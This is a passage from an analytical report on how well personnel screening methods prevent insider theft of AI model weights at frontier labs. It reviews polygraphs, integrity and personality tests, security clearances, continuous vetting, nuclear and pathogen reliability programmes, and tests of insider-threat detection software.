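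The Council thought that these figures overstated the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary use. Laboratory volunteers lie about a recent, clear-cut event and lose little if they fail. Field researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and the polygraph itself helps to produce those confessions. The psychologist William Iacono has used a thought experiment since 1991 to show how misleading this can be. In a simplified version, 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects take a polygraph test that is no more accurate than a coin toss, and 50 from each group fail. The examiner interrogates only those who failed, and 20 of the guilty ones confess. A researcher who counts only the cases settled by a confession will find that the polygraph was right 20 times out of 20. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), in a journal of the American Polygraph Association, questions how he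 constructed the example, but the problem doesn't depend on his numbers.

There is much less research on screening itself. In one simulation of a format that the Department of Energy used on its own staff, the reported sensitivity was about 85 per cent and the specificity about 78 per cent. But when an honest participant failed, examiners looked for an innocent explanation and could then drop that person from the study, which removed some false alarms from the results. In another simulation, examiners missed 66 per cent of the guilty participants. The National Research Council found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 examinations of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and had an accuracy of 0.81. The study did not meet the Council's minimum quality standard, and its questions were about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use.

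Even if the polygraph were as accurate as the flattering figures for the Department of Energy's format suggest, most of its flags at a lab would be false alarms. If 2 of the 400 people with access would do harm, the test would flag, on average, 1.7 of them and about 88 of their innocent colleagues, so about 2 per cent of flags would be correct. The examiner might also follow up on the wrong topic. In several simulations, examiners could tell that someone was lying but not which answer was the lie. A spy pressed on the wrong question can admit to a small breach and seem to have explained the result.

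The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the committee, called it a "blunt instrument", CBS News reported. The Council also warned that some people may be able to deliberately evade detection, and that those who pose major security threats have the strongest incentive and the most resources to do so.

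### Polygraph research since 2003

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the newer polygraph studies in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They found that the quality of research had changed little and that the conclusions of the Council's report still stood. Supporters of the polygraph argue that newer research shows an accuracy of 90 per cent or better, and that the Council's own analysis agrees. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar found that supporters had misrepresented the Council's report. The Council had warned that an accuracy of 0.90 on its scale does not mean 90 per cent of results are correct.

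Iacono has criticised polygraphs for decades, but the American Polygraph Association has also published evidence of their limits. In *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools*, Crewson (2003) estimated the polygraph's sensitivity in field screening at 59 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for medical screening tests. By that estimate, about four in ten of the people a polygraph should catch would pass.

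An examiner's expectations may also affect the result. Center for Inquiry (2005) describes a demonstration in which a few examiners questioned the same employees, and each examiner was told beforehand that a different employee might be guilty. Every examiner judged the named employee deceptive, cleared the others and expressed complete confidence. The National Research Council found only one experiment that planted such expectations before the examination. It showed no effect, but it covered only 28 examinations. The evidence on race is also unsettled. In one unpublished set of training examinations, honest Black examinees failed more often than honest white examinees, but another set of 375 examinations showed no reliable difference.

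### Deterrence and admissions

A polygraph may deter some wrongdoing and lead people to admit things they would otherwise hide. The Council pointed out that both effects depend on what people believe about the test, not on its accuracy.

Relying on employees' belief that the polygraph works is a weak strategy for a frontier lab. AI researchers are used to reading about error rates and could easily look up the National Research Council's report. If the lab exaggerated the polygraph's accuracy to keep them nervous, its managers might come to believe the exaggeration. Field reports of admissions also don't show how many people would have admitted the same things in an ordinary interview. The people most willing to confess are probably not the most dangerous, and Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying. US law also bars most private employers from using the test.

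### Integrity tests

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers give mainly to job applicants. Overt tests contain direct questions about attitudes to theft and other dishonesty, and some also include questions about what applicants have stolen. Personality-based tests disguise their purpose, using questions about traits such as dependability to predict a wider range of problems, including absence, drug use and violence.

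Two large reviews disagree about how well integrity tests work. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) pooled 665 correlations from more than 180 studies and reports. PERSEREC, the defence research centre behind the main collection of spy cases, commissioned the work, which appeared in a journal in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met stricter standards. In the table, a correlation of 0 means that test scores do not predict conduct, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Counterproductive behaviour ranges from theft to lateness.

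| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All counterproductive behaviour | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Behaviour people admitted to | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Behaviour other people reported or recorded | 0.32 | 0.11 for others' reports, 0.15 for employee records |
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |

In both reviews, the tests predict misconduct that people admit much better than misconduct that others observe. This is partly because a candid person will both express a relaxed attitude to stealing on the test and admit to having stolen. Many studies collected the test answers and the admissions at about the same time. In one group of such studies, which gave overt tests to existing employees, Ones and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.99 between the two, which suggests that the two questionnaires measured almost the same thing. Employee records, by contrast, make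 a test look worse than it is because they omit undiscovered misconduct.

For hiring, the most relevant studies test applicants and later compare their scores with misconduct that others observed. Across these studies, Ones and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 for overt integrity tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the correlation with overt tests was only 0.13. They calculated that even if the theft records were very unreliable, correcting for this would raise the correlation to only 0.20.

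Results also depend on who ran the study. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores correlated with job performance at 0.27 in studies by test publishers and at 0.12 in studies by others. Test publishers have a commercial reason to circulate their better results. The earlier review, by Ones and colleagues, took most of its correlations from unpublished material, much of it from test publishers. It found almost no difference between published and unpublished results, but that doesn't rule out bias in test publishers' studies, since those can also appear in journals.

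Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, who wrote the first review, argued in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the second used only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) attributed the second review's cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that, of the first review's studies they could obtain, only about 30 per cent met their criteria. The choice of studies therefore explains much of the gap between the two reviews. A lab does not need to settle the dispute, because even if the higher estimates are right, the tests are too weak to pick out a rare thief.

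### Turning a correlation into flags

Suppose a lab gives an integrity test to the 400 people with access to its weights and flags the 40 with the worst scores. Assume that test scores and the tendency to do harm both follow a bell curve, that their correlation is 0.15, and that the 2 harmful people are those with the strongest tendency. The flagged group will then include 0.4 of the harmful people on average, compared with 0.2 if the lab drew 40 names at random. With a correlation of 0.39, the most favourable of the realistic estimates, the flagged group would include about 0.9 of them, and 39 innocent people would still be under suspicion.

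The same test is more useful when misconduct is common. If 80 of 400 shop workers would steal or regularly miss work, a correlation of 0.15 would make about 11 of the 40 flags correct, compared with 8 by chance. A chain that hires thousands of people may find that worth paying for. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, Sackett describes the case for the tests as depending on whether a workforce chosen with the test misbehaves less than one chosen without it.

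Ones and colleagues reject the objection that low base rates undermine integrity tests. They argue that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn people away anyway, so any test with some validity will reduce the number of mistakes. That is a fair argument for using a test to choose between otherwise equal applicants. It doesn't apply to existing staff, because the lab doesn't need to remove a tenth of them.

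### Faking, minor offences and spies

Applicants have a reason to give flattering answers, but the correlations of 0.39 and 0.29 come from real applicants, so ordinary faking does not make the tests worthless. However, those applicants were mostly applying for jobs in shops and other service businesses. An intelligence service can coach its candidate, and the approved answer to a question about stealing is easy to guess.

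Minor misconduct may also be a poor proxy for espionage. Ones and colleagues suspect that integrity tests mainly measure conscientiousness, since overt tests predict general unruliness better than they predict theft. A patient spy is probably conscientious, and could score better than an honest but disorganised colleague.

The findings for skilled work are more encouraging but less certain. Ones and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.68 between test scores and counterproductive behaviour in highly complex jobs, compared with about 0.4 in simpler ones. They drew no firm conclusion from this because the 0.68 figure comes from 21 correlations covering 2,246 people, and most studies did not describe the jobs well enough for the comparison.

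### Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism

Psychologists have also studied three traits called the Dark Triad. Narcissism involves an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) found that the correlation with counterproductive behaviour was 0.43 for narcissism, 0.25 for Machiavellianism and only 0.07 for psychopathy.

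The figure for narcissism came from nine samples with 2,708 people in total. *Narcissism and counterproductive work behavior (CWB)* (2015) added more data and found a correlation of 0.48 in published studies but 0.15 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies with stronger results were more likely to be published. It also found that some aspects of narcissism, such as feeling entitled and exploiting others, are linked to more misbehavior, while seeing oneself as a leader is linked to less. A lab that used a total narcissism score could therefore flag its more confident managers.

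Later findings differ on which trait matters most. *Portrait of a Workplace Deviant* (Ellen, Alexander and colleagues, 2021) ranked psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but not narcissism, among the most important predictors of misconduct against colleagues and of misconduct against the employer. The low figure for psychopathy in the 2012 review may partly reflect its samples, which included many police officers, soldiers and prison guards. O'Boyle and colleagues found a weaker link between psychopathy and misconduct in jobs with authority over others.

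Some people concerned about catastrophic risks want to screen for such traits in those who will control powerful technology. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, proposed developing tests that people cannot manipulate and using them on heads of government and chief executives. Others have since suggested including staff at AI labs. Althaus and Baumann accept that clever people can easily fool current interviews and questionnaires. They also argue that the most dangerous people have good self-control and avoid prison and therapy, so are rarely diagnosed. As one remedy, they consider asking former colleagues and associates about the person.

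These traits are also much more common than serious insider harm. *What is malevolence* puts the prevalence of psychopathy in the general population at about 2 per cent or more. If a lab's staff were typical, about 8 of the 400 people with access would have psychopathy. If each were five times as likely to do serious harm as a colleague without it, which is a guess, each would have about a 1 in 43 chance of doing so, and removing all eight would on average remove 0.2 of the 2 harmful people.

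The case for examining character is stronger for a chief executive, who can override security controls, than for an engineer. A board appointing a chief executive makes a single decision and has time to speak to dozens of former colleagues. Those colleagues can describe how the candidate treated people and handled rules, which is better evidence than the candidate's score on a self-report questionnaire.

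### Structured interviews

In a structured interview, the employer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers against a fixed scale. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* describes a 2022 reanalysis by Sackett and others, which found that such interviews may predict job performance better than any other method, including tests of cognitive ability. But good job performance doesn't rule out spying, and Ana Montes excelled at her job while spying for Cuba. A lab could still use the format for questions about earlier jobs and outside work, which would make applicants' answers easier to compare.

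## How clearance, continuous vetting and reliability programmes perform

Governments usually draw on several kinds of evidence to decide whom to trust. US agencies combine records, a long questionnaire and interviews into a single decision about each person. About 5.4 million people were subject to this vetting in October 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. No AI company will vet people on that scale. Nuclear plants, weapons sites and pathogen laboratories run smaller programmes that deal with problems closer to a frontier lab's.

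### From questionnaire to appeal

Before a clearance investigation, the agency grades the position by how much damage its holder could do, and the grade determines how deep the investigation goes. The government is cutting the number of grades from five to three, with Secret clearances counted as moderate risk and Top Secret clearances as high risk.

The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages on past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental health care. Knowingly lying on it is a crime. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations.

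An adjudicator compares the applicant's file with the thirteen guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), in force since 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Large unpaid debts, for example, are less of a concern if they came from an illness or a divorce and the applicant is paying them off. The adjudicator should weigh the whole person, including how long ago something happened, and should resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

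An applicant who faces refusal receives a written statement of reasons and can reply to it. Contractors' employees can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022), from the recruitment website ClearanceJobs, counted 462 appeals against Defense Department refusals, of which 127 (27 per cent) succeeded. This isn't necessarily the share of all refusals that were wrong, because only some people appeal, and they can use the time to repay a debt or collect documents that the adjudicator never saw.

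Vetting is slow, though faster than it was. The Performance Accountability Council coordinates vetting reform, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for spring 2026 gives average times for the fastest 90% of cases. High-risk cases took 148 days in the first three months of that year, down from 220 six months earlier, against a goal of 75. Moderate-risk cases took 85 days, against a goal of 40.

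About 80 per cent of new staff can start work after a preliminary check, while the full investigation continues, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. This is risky because the preliminary check can miss problems that the full investigation finds. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, describes a 2017 letter to Congress about 486 contractor employees whom the Defense Department refused clearance. The department had already given 165 of them interim clearances, and 151 of those 165 had hidden a problem that only the full investigation found. The letter doesn't show how often first checks miss problems, because it covers only people who were eventually refused.

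### Refusals and their grounds

No current government-wide refusal rate exists. ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* was the last to list rates by named agency. The CIA denied 8.5 per cent of initial cases and the NSA 6.1 per cent, while the FBI and the State Department each denied 0.1 per cent and the Defense Intelligence Agency 0.0 per cent. Agencies revoked between 0.1 and 2.3 per cent of the clearances they reviewed again.

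The CIA's reported clearance denial rate is 85 times the FBI's, but this probably overstates the difference in strictness. ODNI explained that the FBI and State may drop an applicant at an earlier suitability review, and those cases do not count as clearance denials. Comparisons of refusal rates between AI labs would have the same problem, because a lab that rejects doubtful applicants at interview would report almost no refusals by its security team.

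Figures for the Defense Department are lower. ClearanceJobs (2021) reported that the department denied or revoked an average of about 5,657 clearances a year between fiscal years 2016 and 2019. For fiscal 2021, Jones found 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 completed cases, or 0.22 per cent. But many of the completed cases were not clearance applications, and the two counts may use different definitions.

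Financial concerns are the most common ground for refusal. The 2017 letter lists the guidelines cited in the 486 refusals and in 114 suspensions of people who already had access. A refusal can cite several guidelines.

| Guideline | Cited in 486 refusals | Cited in 114 suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 378 | 6 |
| Personal conduct | 102 | 14 |
| Drugs | 66 | 14 |
| Criminal conduct | 63 | 39 |
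| Foreign influence | 33 | 6 |
| Alcohol | 21 | 1 |
| Psychological conditions | 2 | 11 |

Finances appear in 78 per cent of these refusals, but the evidence that debt predicts misconduct at work is weak, so the most common ground for refusal is a poor guide to what makes people dangerous. One likely reason finances appear so often is that debts are easy to find and hard to dispute. A credit report shows an adjudicator how much someone owes, but there is no comparable record of divided loyalty.

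Drug cases often depend more on the applicant's honesty or future plans than on past use. ClearanceJobs notes that applicants in such appeals had usually failed to disclose their drug use or said they would continue because their state allowed it.

People are almost never denied a clearance, or stripped of one, because of a psychological condition alone. Jones cites a DCSA fact sheet covering 2.36 million Defense Department decisions between 2012 and 2018. About 47,000 involved a psychological issue, and 12 ended in denial or revocation for that reason alone. Another 380 people lost or failed to get a clearance because of a psychological issue combined with something else. DCSA said none of these decisions was based solely on a person having sought treatment.

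### Whether adjudicators agree, and whether they are right

Researchers could test consistency by giving several adjudicators the same anonymised files and counting how often they reached the same decision. There seems to be no public study of this kind for the SEAD-4 guidelines. The range of refusal rates across agencies can't replace one, because agencies differ in their applicants and procedures as well as their judgement.

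Adjudicators also depend on what investigators give them. In 2009 GAO estimated from a sample of Top Secret clearances, granted by the Defense Department in summer 2008, that 87 per cent of the investigation reports lacked required documents. Later the Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private contractor for background investigations, of passing off at least 665,000 incomplete investigations as finished between 2008 and 2012. USIS settled in 2015 without admitting liability. These failures are old, and a missing document doesn't make a decision wrong, but they show that a programme can issue decisions for years without anyone noticing that much of the checking behind them is incomplete.

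Evidence that clearance decisions predict later harm is even harder to find. People who are refused never get the access they might have abused, which is the selective labels problem again. But adjudicators approve many people despite a concern, so an agency could run a partial test by comparing those people's later conduct with that of people whose files were clean. Lundquist and colleagues made a similar comparison for recruits who had felony waivers.

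ODNI, which oversees the process, does not collect evidence of this kind. GAO (2025) found that ODNI assesses progress only by how fast agencies work. Its main goal, to establish and maintain a trusted workforce, is too broad to check results against. GAO also examined 305 statistics on speed from seven agencies and found 63 per cent inaccurate or incomplete. It did not choose the agencies to be representative, but they report on more than 90 per cent of people with clearances.

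### How continuous vetting works

Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, continuous vetting replaces the reinvestigations that were due every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret (Vergun, *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*). DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors' employees now update their questionnaire every five years instead (Jones, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*).

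Software checks enrolled people against criminal, terrorism, credit, financial, foreign-travel and other public records. A new arrest, warrant or bankruptcy can produce an alert. DCSA staff check that the record belongs to the right person, is serious enough to matter and isn't something the government already knows about. If so, an investigator may gather more facts and question the person, and an adjudicator then applies the same thirteen guidelines. The agency can suspend access in the meantime.

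By June 2026, 78 per cent of the people the government vets were enrolled in continuous vetting. People in national security positions were already enrolled. Most of those not yet enrolled were low-risk staff, who are due to be enrolled in 2027, or staff whose jobs require public trust but give no access to secrets. Of the public trust staff, 54 per cent were enrolled. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late.

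The council's report for the last quarter of 2025 gives an average of 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people per quarter (Performance Accountability Council). At that rate, a lab where 400 people could access the weights would receive about 18 alerts a year. If 2 of the 400 would do harm, and each triggered an alert that year, the other 16 alerts would concern other people. A lab would probably receive fewer alerts than this, since well-paid researchers have fewer arrests and unpaid debts than the federal workforce, but that would not mean that a larger share of the alerts identified a thief.

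DCSA (2021) told contractors that continuous vetting of their staff, about 975,000 people, had produced 44,000 valid alerts, mostly about criminal and financial problems. Of these, 19,000 were actionable, meaning that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported the problem. The figures suggest that employees or others had already reported the problems behind more than half of the valid alerts.

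The number of alerts has varied widely. Czyz (2026) of GAO told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that agencies had about 30,000 a quarter to review in fiscal 2023 and more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025. Jones estimated from the council's unlabelled chart that actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 a quarter that summer, then fell to around 50,000 within three months. The council has not explained the drop, but the cause is probably a change in the data sources, thresholds or processing, because federal employees' conduct can't have improved that much so quickly.

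### Finding a problem and preventing harm

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problematic behaviour three years earlier than periodic reinvestigation for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. In its 2021 briefing, it measured the time between an alert and the date the next reinvestigation was due to begin. Much of the gain therefore comes from the long interval between reinvestigations. If they happen every six years and an arrest is equally likely at any time, the next reinvestigation is three years away on average. The estimate also assumes that nobody would have reported the problem in the meantime.

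An early alert prevents harm only if the event comes before the harm, someone reviews the alert in time, and the agency then restricts the person's access. The official figures cover the first stage much better than the rest. The council publishes the number of alerts but not how many led an agency to suspend or revoke a clearance. ODNI asks agencies how long they take to remove someone's access after a validated alert of an imminent threat. Six of the seven agencies GAO examined had incomplete data on this, and DCSA told GAO that its computer systems do not record the information. The time between an alert and the loss of access would be one of the most useful figures for an AI lab, because copying weights could take a few days.

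Alerts also arrive faster than investigators can resolve them. In the spring of 2026, the number awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Contractors complained in September that some people with unresolved alerts were still working in trusted positions, and that an open alert could block an employee from moving to a new contract (ClearanceJobs). DCSA replied that it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned (ExecutiveGov).

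Officials have described successes. In one case, an alert revealed a warrant for attempted murder a day after the incident, five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation (Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*). DCSA worked with the police, who made an arrest. The alert removed a dangerous person from a position of trust and may have prevented a further crime, but the violence had already happened and the police already had a warrant. In another case, an alert three days after enrolment showed that someone was under investigation for planning attacks on US facilities. Continuous vetting passed this existing suspicion from one agency to another that needed to know, which may be its most valuable function.

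Continuous vetting can miss warning signs that never enter a database. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by late 2021, presumably including Teixeira. His colleagues later saw him taking notes on intelligence he had no reason to read, which a search of arrest or credit records could not have revealed.

MeriTalk reported that GAO urged ODNI in 2017 to develop measures of how well continuous evaluation performs, and later found that ODNI still had not assessed this. Agencies and contractors told GAO that continuous vetting reduced risk and saved money, but agencies complained about technology and resources (ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Says Trusted Workforce 2.0 Caused Enhancements, Challenges*). Those answers are useful on cost but less so on risk, because a security office can't easily know how many thefts it has prevented.

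The technology has cost more than planned. The Defense Department expected to finish a new vetting system in 2019 and now aims for the end of fiscal 2027. Czyz put spending on the new and old systems at $2.4 billion up to 2024, with another $2.2 billion to come by 2031. A lab vetting a few hundred people wouldn't need a system of that size, but it also couldn't search most of the government's databases.

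### Reliability programmes at dangerous sites

A clearance mainly assesses whether someone can keep secrets. Reliability programmes at nuclear and biological sites also assess whether a person is currently fit to handle something dangerous, so they examine health and conduct more closely.

| Programme | Who decides on access | Checks before access | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plants | The plant's operator, under federal rules | Records, references, psychological test, drug and alcohol tests | Random tests, observation by colleagues, new record checks |
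| Energy Department's Human Reliability Program | An Energy Department official | Top-level clearance, medical and psychological evaluation, drug and alcohol tests | Yearly medical, supervisory and security reviews, random tests |
| Work with dangerous pathogens | A federal health or agriculture agency, after an FBI check | Search for legal disqualifications | New FBI check every three years; closer observation for the most dangerous agents |

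Nuclear plants are the closest match to an AI lab because a private company decides who gets access. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an operator must verify identity and work history, check criminal and credit records, speak to referees and arrange a psychological assessment before letting anyone enter sensitive areas alone. Operators share information about people who have been denied access or lost it, so a plant can find out whether another has rejected an applicant. The rules also give rejected people the right to have the decision reviewed. AI labs have no similar system for sharing information, and a shared register of suspected staff would be much riskier for employees if they could not challenge their entries.

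Fitness-for-duty rules add drug and alcohol tests before access, after certain accidents and whenever a supervisor has cause for concern. Each year, operators must also carry out at least half as many random tests as they have workers. A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first confirmed positive drug test, for five years after a second, and permanently after trying to cheat the test. For decades, well under 1 per cent of random tests have been positive, and applicants have failed more often than existing staff. These rates measure drug and alcohol use, which matters at a reactor because an impaired worker can cause an accident, but they don't show how many people would commit sabotage.

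The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make one. Each person needs a clearance and a yearly review by a supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist and a security official. A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must immediately remove them from the sensitive work. Under the rules, this removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut someone's pay or benefits. An early report therefore does less harm to an innocent colleague, which may encourage people to speak up.

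Removal figures are easier to find for the armed forces' equivalent, the Personnel Reliability Program. The physician Herbert Abrams studied its records and found that it removed roughly 3 to 5 per cent of its members a year in the 1970s and 1980s. Prominent reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, poor conduct and negligence. More recently, alcohol was the leading concern in contested clearance cases at the Energy Department, and psychological conditions made up 29 of 202 concerns in fiscal 2023, according to Jones. The reasons for removal suggest that the Personnel Reliability Program mostly finds unwell, unhappy or careless people, few of whom would have stolen or sabotaged anything.

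Members of the armed forces' programme have also failed to report colleagues. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. All were in the programme, which relied partly on members reporting one another. Investigators discovered the cheating by accident during a drugs inquiry.

### Pathogens and the case against psychological screening

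Since 2003 the FBI has checked everyone who seeks access to the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list. It looks for specific legal bars, including a serious conviction or indictment, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge, certain immigration statuses, involuntary commitment to a mental institution and suspected links to terrorism. Well under 1 per cent of applicants have failed the check. The bars are clear and quick to apply, but they would not have excluded Ivins for his psychiatric treatment, because he sought it voluntarily.

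After the FBI named Ivins as the anthrax attacker, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether scientists with access to dangerous pathogens needed a reliability programme like the nuclear ones. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board advised against a mandatory national programme. It found little evidence that psychological tests could identify people who would misuse pathogens, and not enough evidence that reliability programmes reduced insider threats to justify the burden on research. It preferred careful references, attentive managers and a culture in which scientists raise concerns about one another.

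The board's members had a professional interest in sparing laboratories new rules, but their judgement of the tests is consistent with the research on integrity and personality questionnaires. The later panel's finding that Ivins's history would have disqualified him does not contradict that judgement, because reading about past burglaries and stalking is very different from predicting crimes from a questionnaire.

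In 2012 the government chose a middle course. It required laboratories to assess the suitability of anyone seeking access to the agents it considered most dangerous, such as anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories must also keep assessing people who have access and give colleagues a way to report concerns. The rule does not require a psychological test.

### What decades without a known disaster can show

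No insider is known to have caused a radiation disaster at a US nuclear plant. Suppose 100,000 people had access for 30 years, or 3 million person-years. The method used earlier for thefts of weights would then put the rate at no more than about one such disaster per million person-years. That rate is low, but it reflects the combined effect of screening, armed guards, locked areas, several independent safety systems in each reactor and the rarity of people who want to cause a meltdown, so screening could account for most of the safety or almost none of it.

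Two cases suggest that the checks let some dangerous people through. Sharif Mobley passed them and worked as a labourer at several US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. Yemeni forces arrested him in 2010 in a sweep against suspected al-Qaeda members, though he is not reported to have done any harm at the plants. In Belgium, in August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor, which badly damaged the turbine and shut the plant for months. Police have never publicly identified the culprit, who was probably an insider with approved access. The sabotage was very expensive, but it did not endanger the reactor, because the plant's design did not depend on every worker being trustworthy.

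The record for pathogens is even weaker evidence. Suppose an insider would carry out an attack like the anthrax letters once every 50 years on average without FBI checks. Even if the checks had no effect, the chance of seeing no such attack in the 23 years since they began would be about 63 per cent.

To estimate the effect of screening, researchers would need to compare similar sites with and without it, or sites that introduced it at different times. Governments have not left any plants unscreened for comparison. Tampering, attempted theft and serious rule-breaking are more common than major incidents, so researchers could detect a difference in them sooner if operators recorded them in the same way.

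Neither record transfers easily to model weights. Weights have obvious buyers and rivals who would benefit from them, while few people could profit from a damaged reactor, so the share of staff tempted to do harm may be higher at a lab. Theft is also easier to miss, because copying a model leaves the original in place. A nuclear site can weigh its uranium to check whether any is missing, although measurement error can mask small losses.

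## Tests of workplace monitoring and of how staff respond to it

Clearances and reliability programmes rely heavily on records, which would not reveal that an engineer started copying files last night. An employer is more likely to learn of that from its computer logs or from the engineer's colleagues. Researchers have tested monitoring software for more than a decade, mostly on invented data. Others have studied whether colleagues report concerns, and how people behave when they know their employer is monitoring them.

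### How detection software works

In a trial funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a program on each workstation recorded logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing. It logged about 1,000 events per person per day. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues condensed these events into more than 100 measures, such as the share of a person's file activity that involved removable drives (*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, 2013).

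The next step is to model normal behaviour. The software can compare someone's day with their own earlier days, their team's or the whole company's, and the results can differ. An accountant who copies 30 files to a USB stick at the end of the quarter may look unusual compared with her previous month but normal compared with her team. In the DARPA trial, comparing people with their own history worked best.

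The software then scores how far each day departs from normal. Older detectors look for rare values or combinations of values. A language-model detector can instead turn each day's log into text and score it by how badly a model trained on ordinary days predicts that text. The software then ranks the days by score and passes the highest to an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation.

A high score from a detector isn't evidence of misconduct. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, points out that a score may be high because the day was unusual for that person, the person differs from those the model learned from, or the log contains details that are hard to predict. In one test, a detector that scored the whole text, including fields for the person's job and personality, ranked an insider's harmful days above the same insider's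 normal days 68 per cent of the time. Scoring only the record of what the person did raised this to 85 per cent, so some of the original score had reflected who the person was.

### Tests on simulated companies

Most published tests use data that Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme and the company ExactData generated for DARPA. The data imitate about 500 days of logs from a large organisation, with a few scripted insiders. One insider browses job sites and then copies files to a USB drive. Another, angry about layoffs, uploads documents to Dropbox.

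*OrgForge-IT* cites an average F1 score of 0.99 for existing detection methods on these data. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, and 1 is perfect. The same methods averaged 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulation with more varied attacks.

One reason for the high scores is that insiders are far too common in the most popular version of the data, which has 70 among 1,000 users. A later, harder version has 5 among 4,000. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used the easier version and less than a quarter used the harder one. The studies rarely reported how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider, which is what a security team most needs to know.

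Researchers often make the test easier still by discarding most of the normal activity. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model detector on the version with 70 insiders. The detector caught 98.7 per cent of the malicious entries and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of the normal ones, and 93 per cent of its flags were correct. For all three figures to hold, about a quarter of the test entries must have been malicious. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports that 7,316 of the 32.8 million activities in the full data are malicious, or about one in 4,500. If the detector's error rates stayed the same there, only about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Li and colleagues had also tuned their instructions to the model on 4,000 entries from the same data set.

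In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) used a version with 2,000 employees but tested their detector only on the logs of the 99 insiders. They kept each insider's longest burst of harmful activity and a little of the normal activity around it, so 46 per cent of the test windows were malicious. They acknowledge that this affects the scores. The test is still a fair way to compare two detectors, which was their aim, but it gives little indication of how often innocent staff would trigger false alarms.

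The simulated employees are also too predictable. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how the data were made and warns that the logs were much "cleaner" than the real ones the programme later used. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real logs to copy, so they chose most of the settings by judgement. They say such data can show whether software finds the people who use USB drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be thieves. A detector that scores well on the data can therefore find the simulated insiders, but may not find real ones.

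### The DARPA trial on real logs

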